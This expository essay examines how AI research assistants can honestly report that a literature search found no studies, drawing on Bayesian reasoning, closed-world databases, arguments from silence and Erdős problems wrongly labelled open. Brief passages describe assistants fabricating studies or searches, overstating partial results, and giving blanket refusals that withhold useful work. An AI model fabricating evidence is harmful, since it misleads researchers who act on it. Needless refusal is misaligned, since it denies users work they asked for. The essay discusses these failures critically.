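# Reporting that no studies exist: how AI research assistants can do it and how to test them

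## What it means to report that no studies exist

Researchers use AI assistants to search the scientific literature, summarise it and answer questions from it. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists literature search among the activities that such an assistant supports under close human direction. Users usually want to know what studies have found, but sometimes they want to know whether any study exists. If the assistant finds none, it can give a *report of absence*, a statement that a described search found no study on the question, with some indication of how far this supports the stronger statement that no such study exists. The stronger statement is a *non-existence claim*. People often treat the two as the same, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from the difference between them.

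Suppose nobody has run a randomised trial of whether standing desks reduce errors among air traffic controllers, and a researcher asks whether one exists.

The assistant might invent a study, complete with two authors, a journal, a year, a sample of 84 controllers and an 11 per cent fall in errors. The user then believes that the question has an answer. A user who looks up the reference wastes ten minutes and trusts the assistant less, while one who doesn't may cite the trial in a grant application, or drop plans for a real one because somebody seems to have done it already.

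The assistant might instead give a *generic refusal*, such as "I don't have enough information to answer that." Its appeal is that it makes no claim about the literature and so cannot misstate it. But the user learns almost nothing from it, because an assistant could give the same answer after searching six databases or none. If a good trial exists, the user won't learn of it from the refusal, and either way they have to start the search from the beginning.

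A report of absence might read: "I searched PubMed, Scopus and a trial register on 3 December, with the terms below. I found no trial in air traffic controllers and two in call-centre staff. I could have missed a thesis, or an internal report by an aviation authority." The user then knows where the gap seems to be and where to look next. But if a trial does exist, the report can do harm. A researcher may spend two years repeating the trial, or claim in print to be first, and a doctor may treat a patient as though there were no relevant evidence. Describing the search limits this harm, because a reader who knows the field may notice that the assistant left out the database where ergonomics trials tend to appear.

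The call-centre trials are *near matches*, meaning studies that differ from the question in one core part, here the population. Mentioning near matches helps as long as they aren't presented as the answer, which is a temptation for human authors too. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), a literature review about large collections of academic e-books, asks readers to take every negative statement in it as "not located" under the stated search protocol, and never as proof that no such work exists. It reports the absences anyway, partly because the alternative, "quietly substituting an adjacent study", would misrepresent the field.

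### Four findings that people call "no evidence"

Someone who says "there is no evidence that standing desks reduce controllers' errors" could be describing any of four situations:

- A search took place and found no study on the question.
- Studies exist, but they are inconclusive: their results fit a large benefit and also fit no benefit.
- Studies exist and found no effect, with enough data to rule out any effect worth having.
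- The assistant did not look, or could not, because it had no search tool or the tool failed.

The sensible next step depends on the case. If the assistant found no study, the researcher might run one. If the trials were inconclusive, the next step is to run a larger one or pool the small ones. If good evidence shows no effect, the researcher should probably work on something else. If the assistant never searched, someone should search the literature.

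Medical statisticians have long complained that their colleagues mistake inconclusive studies for studies that found no effect. The best-known complaint is a short note in the *British Medical Journal* by Altman and Bland (1995), *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. By convention, researchers call a result "not significant" when its P value exceeds 5 per cent, and they often call a trial with such a result "negative". Altman and Bland object that "negative" implies the trial showed that the treatments do not differ, when usually it has only failed to show a difference.

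Altman and Bland's main example is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding varicose veins of the gullet. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. A trial of that size had only a 5 per cent chance of a significant result even if the treatments differed by the amount they were looking for. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95 per cent confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five had significant results individually, but all 24 pooled together showed a 22 per cent reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland attribute a long delay in recognising the drugs' value to the non-significant results of most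 of the individual trials.

Halsey (2025) writes in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that many biologists still read a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, although conventional P values can only count against the hypothesis of no effect, never for it. Supporting that hypothesis takes a lot of data and other tools, such as equivalence tests, which check whether any effect is too small to matter. Burton, in a post for Cochrane UK (part of an organisation that produces reviews of medical evidence), accepts the verdict "does not work" after a large body of evidence, large numbers of patients and the appropriate tests. An assistant that found no studies has no data, so it has no basis for saying that standing desks do not help.

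Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears "there is no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether this means that there is no information at all. A good assistant would answer that question before the user had to ask. Their argument also applies to the search itself. A careless search, like the octreotide trial, would probably have found nothing whether or not there was anything to find. How much an empty result proves depends on how likely the search was to find relevant studies if they existed.

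Failure to look is the easiest of the four to miss, because an assistant can write "I am not aware of any studies" whether or not it has searched. Designers of AI research agents have begun to write rules against this. *InsightPro* (2026) forbids agents to claim novelty from memory alone, requires them to phrase the query in at least three distinct ways, and warns, "An empty search result is not proof of novelty." *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) counts a search only when the agent has retrieved and read the source.

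### Why a non-existence claim is hard to establish

In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper pointed out an asymmetry between general and particular statements. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans can prove it. The reverse is true of "there is a black swan", which a single sighting proves and no number of failed searches can refute.

"Someone has run this trial" is an existential statement, like the one about the black swan. Denying it means making a general statement about every study ever done, namely that none is a randomised trial of standing desks in air traffic controllers. Finding one such trial would refute that statement, but even a hundred failed searches would not prove it, since the trial may be somewhere those searches didn't cover.

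A finite number of studies have been completed by any given date, so in principle someone could check them all, but in practice nobody has a complete list. Even finding the right papers doesn't always settle the matter. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a case in which AI-Scientist-v2, a program that carries out computational research, stated that earlier work on a certain kind of method had not separately tested whether one ingredient was sufficient. Abstracts for four related works were available to check this claim. But an abstract does not list every experiment in a paper, and both an automated assessment and a human one judged the claim unverifiable.

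The statement "this search, with these terms, on this date, returned no such trial" is much easier to defend than "no such trial exists", because it describes a single event and another person can repeat the search to check it. A report of absence starts with such a statement and infers non-existence from it. That inference may be strong or weak, but it is never a proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* treats the word "new" similarly, using it to mean only that nobody found the result in the literature within reach at the time. The verdict can change when more of the literature becomes accessible.

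### When "not found" may count as "false"

In some settings, a failed search settles the question. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the example of an airline's database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, the user can conclude that it does not. Reiter called this the *closed-world assumption*, under which whatever the database neither contains nor implies is false. Under the *open-world assumption*, a missing fact is unknown.

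A second example in the same paper shows how the two assumptions lead to different answers. A database lists four teachers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and records that *a* and *b* teach student B. Who does not teach B? Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is *c* and *d*. Under the open-world assumption, the database yields no names, because it contains no entry stating that anyone does *not* teach B. Designers could add such entries, but negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, so they leave them out and treat a missing entry as "no". Reiter noted that this convention "presumes total knowledge" of the domain, and that one real gap, such as not knowing whether *a* teaches student C, is enough to make it unsafe.

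Like the airline's database, databases of scientific papers contain only positive entries, because nobody publishes a list of the trials that nobody ran. But the airline's database is complete, which is why we can safely infer that a flight missing from it does not exist. Databases of papers are incomplete, so a missing trial may be unpublished, or published in a journal that the database does not index.

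A *local* closed-world assumption is a compromise between the two rules. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) defines it as counting "not found" as "false" only for kinds of fact that someone has declared complete. This fits the literature better, since parts of it do have complete lists. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) works through the question of whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. All three versions of the evidence list the same titles, and none contains the phrase. If the titles are the top twenty results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown. If they are the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If they are the complete index of the main track only, the answer is unknown, because the question covered every track.

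Finding no study justifies answering "no" only when the evidence is complete within its scope, S(E), and the scope of the question, S(q), falls entirely inside it (S(q) ⊆ S(E)). A complete register of one aviation authority's trials could therefore justify "this authority ran no such trial" but not "nobody did".

Language models do not apply this condition reliably. Min and colleagues gave three smaller models pairs of cases with the same question and facts, changing only what the evidence covered. Without a stated rule, the models answered with a firm "no" in 37 to 76 per cent of the cases where "unknown" was correct. They did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that the evidence was incomplete. Under the four main prompts, they recognised such sources as incomplete at most 28 per cent of the time. This is especially worrying for literature search, because a page of search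 results seldom includes a notice that it is incomplete.

Belardinelli and colleagues found many cases of the opposite error when the prompt stated the rule outright. Mistral Medium 3.5 answered 96 per cent of all their questions correctly, but only 57 per cent of those where the prompt had declared the relevant facts complete, so that a missing one was false. On these it often answered "unknown" instead. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right, so the task is possible and clearly posed. Both experiments used short, tidy cases, and neither shows how the strongest models of late 2026 handle a real search. They do show that a model can err in either direction, and that general caution corrects only one of the errors.

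### Why a report of absence is more than abstention

Researchers who test language models use *abstention* for any response that withholds an answer. Their scoring rules usually don't distinguish a generic refusal from a report of absence. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a grading model counts a response as an abstention if it explicitly expresses uncertainty, regardless of accuracy. Both "I can't determine this" and a page of careful search history would count. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) goes further by requiring its assistant to return one fixed marker when the collection of papers does not support an answer. The score is the fraction of such questions on which it does so.

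These rules are reasonable for preventing fabrication, but they do not measure whether the user learned anything true about the literature. A model could score perfectly on the unanswerable questions by refusing everything, which is why Min and colleagues included cases where "no" was the right answer and "unknown" was a mistake. Telling one model, Qwen3.5-9B, to prefer "unknown" if in doubt made it more cautious but no better at distinguishing the cases. Its unjustified "no" answers fell from 27 to 13 per cent, while its unjustified "unknown" answers rose from 13 to 31 per cent.

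*Traceable Scholarship* (2026), a paper on AI tools for the humanities, proposes something closer to a report of absence. When its system finds too little material, it should state that it found no supporting evidence within the current knowledge base and retrieval scope. This wording limits the claim to what was searched, but the user must still work out what the scope was and how much the failure to find evidence proves.

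A full report of absence supplies both, but it is an assertion, so it can be false in ways that a refusal can't. The assistant may misdescribe its search. Claiming to have searched Scopus when it did not is fabrication, just as inventing a citation is. Or it may describe the search accurately but conclude too much from it, as when it runs three quick queries and reports that "nobody has studied this". So, unlike a model that abstains, the assistant has to actually search and then judge soundly how good the search was.

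### Tools that look for precedents, and the terms for judging a search

There is demand for such answers. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, launched four agents on a public platform. One, Owl, specialises in the question "Has anyone done X before?" and was previously called HasAnyone (Skarlinski, Nadolski and colleagues, 2025, *FutureHouse Platform*). The nonprofit's commercial spinout, Edison Scientific, now offers Precedent, a tool also formerly called HasAnyone, which "determines whether a research idea has been tried before", according to the company's *Overview*. Popper's asymmetry applies to that promise. An earlier study settles the matter once the user confirms it, but an empty result shows only that the tool failed to find one.

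Owl and Precedent are *search agents*, language models that call a search tool, read the results and may search again before answering. In Anthropic's customer story *FutureHouse powers scientific discovery agents with Claude*, Michael Skarlinski of FutureHouse describes the process as forming a sub-hypothesis, judging the quality of the results and perhaps running a different search. Being able to search again is very important here, since a first query often fails only because other researchers used different words.

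People did this work long before AI agents did. A *systematic review* is a study of existing studies. Reviewers define a question, decide in advance which studies will qualify, search several databases, screen the results and describe each step so that others can repeat it. Sometimes they find no qualifying studies, and they publish that result.

Reviewers and search engineers judge a search by two proportions. *Recall*, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of all relevant studies that the search finds. *Precision* is the share of the retrieved items that are relevant. If ten relevant studies exist and a search returns forty items, eight of them relevant, recall is 80 per cent and precision is 20 per cent. For most everyday questions a user would prefer higher precision, because irrelevant papers waste time. For a claim that no studies exist, recall matters most, because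 a single missed study makes the claim false. Skarlinski accordingly says that Owl "emphasizes recall".

*Coverage* is the share of existing studies that a database contains and can return. It limits recall because no query can retrieve a paper that the database lacks. *Missing data as data* uses crime figures to show why coverage matters. If no one reports a burglary, that is stronger evidence that there were none when 99 per cent of the population has answered than when 10 per cent has, but it is not proof in either case.

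If a search finds no relevant studies, its recall (the share of existing relevant studies that it found) is undefined when none exist and zero when any do. The searcher sees no studies in either case, so they have to estimate how good the search was from something other than its result.

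## How much an unsuccessful search proves

Suppose an assistant searches for a randomised trial of standing desks in air traffic controllers and finds none. How likely it is that one exists anyway depends on *p*, the probability that such a trial exists as judged before the search, and *s*, the chance that the search would have found it if it does.

If p = 0.3, then out of 1,000 questions of this kind, 300 have a study and 700 don't. A search with s = 0.9 finds the study for 270 of the 300 and misses it for 30. It also finds nothing for the 700 questions without a study. That makes 730 empty results, and a study exists for 30 of them, or about 4 per cent. A weaker search, with s = 0.6, misses 120 of the 300, so a study exists for 120 of its 820 empty results, or about 15 per cent.

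The general formula is

P(a study exists, given that the search found none) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The term p(1 − s) is the probability that a study exists and the search misses it. The term 1 − p is the probability that none exists, in which case the search will find nothing, provided the assistant doesn't invent a study or count a near match as one that qualifies.

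The table applies the formula to a few values of p and s.

| Probability before the search (p) | s = 0.3 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 23% | 15% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 62% | 48% | 19% | 2% |

A good search can leave more doubt than a poor one if the study was more likely to exist to begin with. The table also shows that a search must be very thorough to support a confident claim that no study exists. To lower the probability that one exists from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, s must be nearly 98 per cent.

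The same rule is simpler in odds, because an empty search multiplies the odds by 1 − s. A probability of 30 per cent is odds of 3 to 7. With s = 0.9, an empty search changes these to 0.3 to 7, which is the same 4 per cent as before.

### Several studies, and searches that miss them together

The calculation so far assumes that at most one study exists. If there are several, the searcher needs to find only one to learn that the question has been studied. Suppose three exist and the search finds each independently with probability 0.6. It misses all three with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent. If the prior probability that the question has been studied is p = 0.3, an empty result leaves a probability of under 3 per cent that the three studies exist, against 15 per cent for a single study. It is therefore reasonable to be surprised when a search on a popular subject finds nothing,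 because if anyone had studied it, several people probably would have.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the search misses each study independently. Suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that all three studies lie outside the index, perhaps because it doesn't cover that kind of publication. The chance of missing everything is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.064, or about 25 per cent. Better queries in the same index can reduce the 0.064 towards zero, but the total can't fall below 20 per cent. By the formula, the probability that the studies exist is about 10 per cent after the first unsuccessful search, and it would still be just under 8 per cent after an unlimited number of them. Searching a second index that covers different publications would help more than any amount of rewording.

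Search agents can also miss on the same questions when every study is in the index, because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose three agents each succeed 90 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 30 per cent of the time on the other half, which averages 60 per cent. If their errors are otherwise independent, all three fail on about 17 per cent of questions, nearly all of them from the hard half. If each agent had a 60 per cent chance on every question, all three would fail on only 6.4 per cent.

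Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarQuest*, report real examples of searches that missed existing papers. They built a benchmark of 1,111 computer-science questions, each with between 5 and 200 correct papers, and ran three agents for finding academic papers on all of them. On 20 questions (1.8 per cent), none of the agents found a single correct paper, although for each of these PaSa examined an average of 895 candidate papers, SPAR 613 and PaperScout 408.

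One of the 20 questions asked for papers showing that autonomous robots outperform robots under remote human control. There were nine, and all three agents missed all of them. Each agent usually found about a third of the correct papers on such comparison questions. If each agent had a one-in-three chance of finding each paper, independent of the other agents and papers, all three would miss all nine about once in 57,000 questions. At that rate, we would expect none of these total misses in a benchmark of 1,111 questions, but there were 20.

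The agents used the same database, but Pan and colleagues mainly blame the direction of the searches. The agents found papers related to the robot question but no evidence for the comparison it was about. Another question was for papers on remote replication, a way of copying data, but not on local replication. The agents searched for the excluded term and found none of the eight correct papers. Once a search has turned up papers on the wrong topic, following their citations may only lead to more papers on that topic.

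A more ordinary question, about deep reinforcement learning for summarising video, has 11 correct papers. PaperScout found them all. SPAR missed three, and PaSa missed the same three and one more. If PaSa's four misses were random, they would include all three of SPAR's only about 2 per cent of the time. PaperScout found one of the three, *Video Storytelling*, only by following citations. The title contains neither "summarisation" nor "reinforcement learning".

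Some of the 20 failures may be due to errors in the answer key. Language models chose most of the correct papers, and human experts who checked 150 of these choices fully agreed with 129. But if a search found none of the papers in an answer key, reporting that no studies exist would be correct only if the key was wrong about every paper.

Three empty searches provide much less than three times the evidence of one if the searchers share an index, a vocabulary or a misreading of the question. If an assistant runs five copies of itself and all five find nothing, that is little more evidence than one or two empty searches would provide.

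### Arguments from silence

Historians had to interpret empty searches long before databases existed. In an *argument from silence*, a historian infers that something did not happen because a source does not mention it. The strength of the inference depends on whether the source would have mentioned the event if it had happened.

Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* describes the philosopher Timothy McGrew's way of judging this. The method uses three probabilities: that the author noticed the event if it happened, that he recorded it if he noticed it, and that the record, if he made one, survived and is known to historians today. Multiplying the three gives a rough value for what this report calls s (strictly a minimum, since the evidence could also have arrived by another route).

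The product of the three probabilities falls quickly as each one decreases. If the event is initially as likely as not to have happened, and each of the three probabilities is 0.9, silence raises the probability that it did not happen from 50 to 79 per cent. If each is 0.67, silence raises it to less than 60 per cent.

Milstead's main example has more links. The Victorian writer Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's writings are lost, so Cassels relied on Eusebius, a later church historian who described them and did not mention that Papias had referred to either Gospel. J. B. Lightfoot objected at the time that Cassels had inferred what Papias knew from the fact that "C does not say that A says anything of B", where C is Eusebius, A is Papias and B is either Gospel. This argument needs six probabilities, three for Papias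 and three for Eusebius. If each is 0.95, the argument is about as strong as the three-link argument with probabilities of 0.9. If each is 0.6, it raises the probability of Cassels's conclusion from 50 to about 51 per cent.

An assistant makes Cassels's argument whenever it reads a review article, sees no mention of a trial and concludes that there was none. This inference is sound only if the reviewers would have found such a trial, counted it as relevant and mentioned it in the part the assistant read.

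A direct search finds an existing trial only if someone who ran the trial wrote it up, the index contains the report, the query retrieves it, and the assistant recognises it in the results. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success given the ones before, s is about 66 per cent. With p = 0.3, an empty search then leaves a 13 per cent probability that the trial exists, even though no single step looked unreliable. The assistant can remove the first step by claiming only that no *published* trial exists. That claim is easier to support, and for many purposes it is all the user needs.

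### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

Altman and Bland's title, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, is a much older slogan. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces its earliest known appearance to an 1895 dispute about how certain foreign boulders reached England. Most geologists thought glaciers had carried them. Henry Howorth thought Danish pirates had brought some of them as anchors, and asked where the ridge of debris was that a glacier would have left. Thomas Sheppard replied that there was a possible ridge, and that in any case absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, a remark he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

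Two years later Bell argued that the sea had never covered the land in question, because nobody had found convincing traces of it. He had a good reason for this apparent exception to his own rule. He thought that s was high, since a sea would have left traces "in innumerable localities all over the country" and geologists should have found some.

The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the argument a general form in 2009. He relies on the *law of likelihood*, which holds that evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes that evidence more probable, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. A search is more likely to find a trial if one exists than if none does. It is therefore less likely to come up empty if one exists, because the probabilities of finding and not finding a trial add up to one in each case. So as long as a search had any chance of success, an empty result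 always favours non-existence, and the slogan is false if taken literally.

How wrong the slogan is depends on s. An empty result is certain if no study exists and has probability 1 − s if one does. At s = 0.9, an empty result is ten times as likely when there is no study as when there is one, which is strong evidence that none exists. At s = 0.05, it is only 1.05 times as likely, and a 30 per cent probability that a study exists falls to 29 per cent. The slogan is then nearly right, and Sober thinks people repeat it because, when something makes a small difference, "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference". The slogan is exactly right only at s = 0, as when the search tool crashed or the index could not have contained the study.

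Altman and Bland's example passes this test. The octreotide trial had a 5 per cent chance of detecting the expected difference, the same as the conventional chance of a significant result when the treatments do not differ. A non-significant result was therefore equally likely whether or not the expected difference existed, so it was no evidence either way.

The slogan does contain some good advice, since even strong evidence of absence may not be enough to assert absence. If the probability that somebody has run a trial is p = 0.9, an empty search with s = 0.9 lowers it only to 47 per cent, so the trial is still about as likely to exist as not. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, similarly consider arguments that logic textbooks call fallacies, such as "nobody has proved that ghosts exist, so they don't", to be weak rather than unsound.

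Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, defends the slogan on other grounds. He imagines an expedition that digs for a fossil of an intermediate form between two species. If it finds the fossil, everyone must agree that the form existed. If it finds nothing, how strongly that counts against the form depends on how likely the form was to fossilise and how likely the diggers were to hit on the right place. Scientists will estimate these probabilities differently. They will agree that the empty dig counts against the form to some degree, but unless they agree on the degree, they can't choose between concluding that it never existed and concluding that they "have not looked nearly hard enough". Strevens therefore proposes reading the slogan as a claim about *objective* evidence, meaning evidence whose strength does not vary with the personal assumptions of whoever weighs it.

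This is a serious problem for literature search too, but less severe than for fossils, because anyone can test a search by taking a hundred published trials and counting how many it finds. Nobody can test a fossil expedition that way, since that would require burying intermediate forms for it to find.

### Where the two numbers can come from

Such a check, the known-item test, is the most direct way to estimate s for a particular search. A benchmark can provide a rougher estimate in advance, but an average over all questions can be far off for a particular type of question. On a subset of 100 questions from the same benchmark, the best model that Pan and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6-Sol, found 65 per cent of the correct papers overall. It found 82 per cent when the question named a particular setting, such as a dataset, and about 40 per cent when the question excluded something. If at most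 one study exists, p = 0.3 and those recall figures are used as values of s, the probability that the study exists after an empty search by the same model is 7 per cent when the question names a setting and 20 per cent when it excludes something.

Recall also differs from s, the chance that a search finds at least one study. The two are equal when there is exactly one study to find. When there are many, s is usually much higher, which is how PaperScout could find only 35 per cent of the correct papers on average while it was rare for all three agents to find none. But the study most likely to make a claim of non-existence wrong is a single trial run years ago, and the benchmark has no questions with fewer than five correct papers, so its low rate of total failure is little evidence of how often a search would miss such a trial.

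Estimating p is harder. A benchmark can't supply a value if all its questions have answers. An assistant's operator could record past questions of the form "has anyone studied X?" and calculate the share for which a study turned out to exist. This would be a decent starting point, but p also depends on how much the user has already searched. It is lower when the user has spent a week looking than when they have just thought of the question.

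One can then adjust p for the particular case. An obvious question in a large and old field probably has a study, especially if the study would be cheap to run. A trial in air traffic controllers needs the cooperation of an aviation authority, which lowers p. The two trials in call-centre staff probably raise p a little, since they show that somebody is interested in the subject.

None of this will produce a precise number. Milstead quotes the philosopher John Lange, who doubted that historians could ever establish such probabilities empirically, because the event may be the only one of its type. Lange accepted that they would have to go on relying on "their hunches". Milstead responds by using the highest and lowest values that one could reasonably defend. If p is between 0.1 and 0.5 for the standing-desk trial, and s is between 0.6 and 0.9, then the probability that the trial exists after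 an empty search is between 1 and 29 per cent. An assistant that reported "4 per cent" would be hiding that range. Even at 29 per cent, it is more likely than not that nobody has run the trial.

### What an assistant can say without them

If the assistant can estimate s but not p, it can leave p to the user. When told that "a search like this finds such a trial about nine times in ten", a user who knows the field can divide their own odds that the trial exists by ten. If the assistant can estimate p but not s, then p is an upper limit, since an empty search can only lower the probability. An idea that had a 5 per cent chance of having been tested has at most a 5 per cent chance after an empty search, however bad the search was.

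If the assistant can estimate neither, it should not make up a percentage or write "probably nobody has studied this", which is also an estimate. It can describe the search and say that the result makes it less likely that a trial exists, but that it can't tell by how much. If the search never ran properly, the assistant can't draw even that conclusion. Strevens sets aside the expedition whose truck broke down on the way to the fossil fields, because its failure to report a fossil is no evidence about fossils.

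A user who can see which databases the assistant searched, and with which terms, may be able to judge how strongly an unsuccessful search suggests that no studies exist. An aviation psychologist, for example, will know whether a trial in air traffic controllers would normally turn up in PubMed. Strevens would object that knowing the direction of the evidence is worthless without knowing its strength, and he would have a point if the assistant reported only the direction.

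Brewer's view that an absence that is only weak evidence can still be worth taking seriously, because of the inquiries it prompts, also has some merit. His example is the debate over when the Earth's plates began to move. Certain rocks that may form only when one plate slides under another are almost entirely missing from the older geological record. Rocks that old often don't survive, so the gap may mean little. But treating it as evidence led geologists to ask whether erosion could have destroyed those rocks, or whether a hotter Earth would have formed them in the first place. Brewer's argument gives a reason to investigate but doesn't change the probability. For the standing-desk question, it would be useful to find out whether aviation authorities publish their own trials, and an assistant that doesn't know p or s can still tell the user to ask them.

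## How often claims that nothing exists have been wrong

A searcher who can't estimate either probability can still look at how often similar claims have been wrong. The record is unusually clear in mathematics, where one website lists hundreds of problems as unsolved. Since October 2025, several groups have used AI to check whether they really are.

### What "open" means for an Erdős problem

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, wrote more than 1,500 papers and left unsolved problems throughout them. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, began listing the problems in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones were solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. His website marks each problem as "open" or "solved". On 31 October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open.

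Labeling a mathematics problem "open" is closer to reporting that no solution was found, without describing the search, than to stating a fact about mathematics. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that in practice the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. Bloom uses "open" more modestly, to mean that he personally does not know of a solution, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

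Mathematicians lose time when they mistake a solved problem for an unsolved one. Mehtaab Sawhney, who wrote the relevant part of the paper with Mark Sellke of OpenAI, worked on problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to other students as a beautiful question. He eventually found the solution in a 1976 paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős", a title that could fit many papers.

### GPT-5 and the ten "unsolved" problems

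In autumn 2025 Sawhney and Sellke asked OpenAI's GPT-5 about every problem that the website listed as open. They gave it a link to each problem or a screenshot, and told it to search for a solution or partial progress despite the label. It found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more. Sawhney and Sellke report no case in which it falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

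Sellke accurately announced the ten on social media as problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025) also reported. GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom didn't know about. Weil deleted his post, and The Decoder reported that the researchers admitted the mistake. The paper that followed in November describes the ten as previously published solutions that GPT-5 had located.

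Weil's post treated "Bloom knows of no solution" as "no solution exists". The ten papers showed that the "open" label had been wrong for ten problems. If about 700 problems were labelled open when the search began, it showed that roughly 1.4 per cent of the labels were false.

### Google's study of 700 open problems

Two months later a team led by Google DeepMind went through the list again, this time mainly trying to solve the problems. The team ran Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research, on the 700 problems then marked open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia's own checker passed 212 of its answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these, and found 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 answered a different question,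 often a trivial one, because of a faulty problem statement or a misread definition.

Nine of the 13 problems had already been solved. For five, Aletheia reported that the solution was in the literature. It solved the other four, and the mathematicians then found earlier solutions. When the team first posted the paper, in January 2026, they counted eight previously solved problems and five apparently new solutions. They reclassified one of the five in February, after Wouter van Doorn, a frequent commenter on Bloom's website, pointed out that Aletheia's construction for problem 935 matched one he had posted in November on the page for problem 367, a nearly identical problem.

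Nine of 700 labels is 1.3 per cent, but nine of 13 correct answers is 69 per cent. The first rate is low partly because Aletheia gave no usable answer to most of the problems, so the team learned little about whether those labels were right. The second is high because a problem that an AI system could solve in December 2025 was often easy enough for somebody to have solved it before. Feng and colleagues attribute the "open" status of the 13 to "obscurity rather than difficulty". In the previous section's terms, *p*, the probability that an answer exists, is high for an easy question, even when an expert has searched and found nothing.

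The label "open" is much safer for a famous problem. Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026, was one of his best known, and a published counterexample would hardly have escaped all the many mathematicians who knew it. AI systems have also become far better at solving such problems. Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, recalls that people could at first laugh off the AI solutions because many were already in the literature. He then describes a model producing PhD-level research in about an hour. An "open" label can now be out of date because an AI system has just solved the problem.

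### Why people had missed the solutions

The earlier answers were in a wide range of places, as some of the cases from the two papers show.

| Problem | Where the earlier answer was | What made it hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 515 | A 1984 paper on a more general question | Different vocabulary, and no mention of Erdős |
| 1043 | A 1961 paper | A side comment between two theorems, resting on a 1959 paper in German |
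| 1089 | A 1981 paper | An offhand remark whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked |
| 333 | A 1977 paper by Erdős and a co-author | Older than the question |
| 707 | A 1947 paper | An offhand example, decades older than the question |
| 659 | A 2014 blog post, which had most of the solution | Not in a journal |
| 397 | A 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team | Not in the research literature |

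Differences in wording caused much of the problem. Problem 515 asks whether certain integrals of an entire function (one that is smooth everywhere on the complex plane) are finite along some path. The 1984 paper proves a result about subharmonic functions, a broader class, and the answer follows because the logarithm of an entire function's size is subharmonic. A searcher using the problem's wording would probably never have found the paper. Even a searcher who found it would need to check that its definition of "subharmonic" allows for the points where the logarithm becomes infinite. A later survey explains the connection on page 27 of its 256 pages.

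For problem 1043 the right paper was easier to identify, since it solved several of the 16 problems that Erdős and his co-authors had posed together. But its answer to 1043 takes only a few lines, and many readers overlooked it, including the paper's reviewer for MathSciNet, the main index of mathematical publications. Anyone who relied on the review, or on an abstract, would have concluded that the paper left the problem open.

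When keyword searches fail, researchers usually follow citations, but this has limits too. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, and very few of the citing papers concern that problem. GPT-5 Pro found the solution at the first attempt when Bubeck and colleagues gave it a screenshot. When an answer is older than its question, as with Problems 333 and 707, no chain of later citations leads from the question to the answer.

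An existing solution can be missed when a key result is barely in print, as happened with Problem 281. In January 2026 Neel Somani obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro, and the mathematician Terence Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Another user of Bloom's website then noticed that the answer follows from a 1936 result of Erdős and Harold Davenport combined with a theorem by the mathematician Rogers. Tao could find Rogers's theorem in print only in a 1966 book, which was apparently not available online. The AI proof was still new, as Feng and colleagues note, but known results had been enough to solve the problem since before Erdős posed it.

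### How claims to be first have fared

Researchers often write "to our knowledge, this is the first study" of a question, which is a claim that no earlier study exists. The words "to our knowledge" make the claim hard to refute, because it can be true even if there is an earlier study that the researchers didn't know about.

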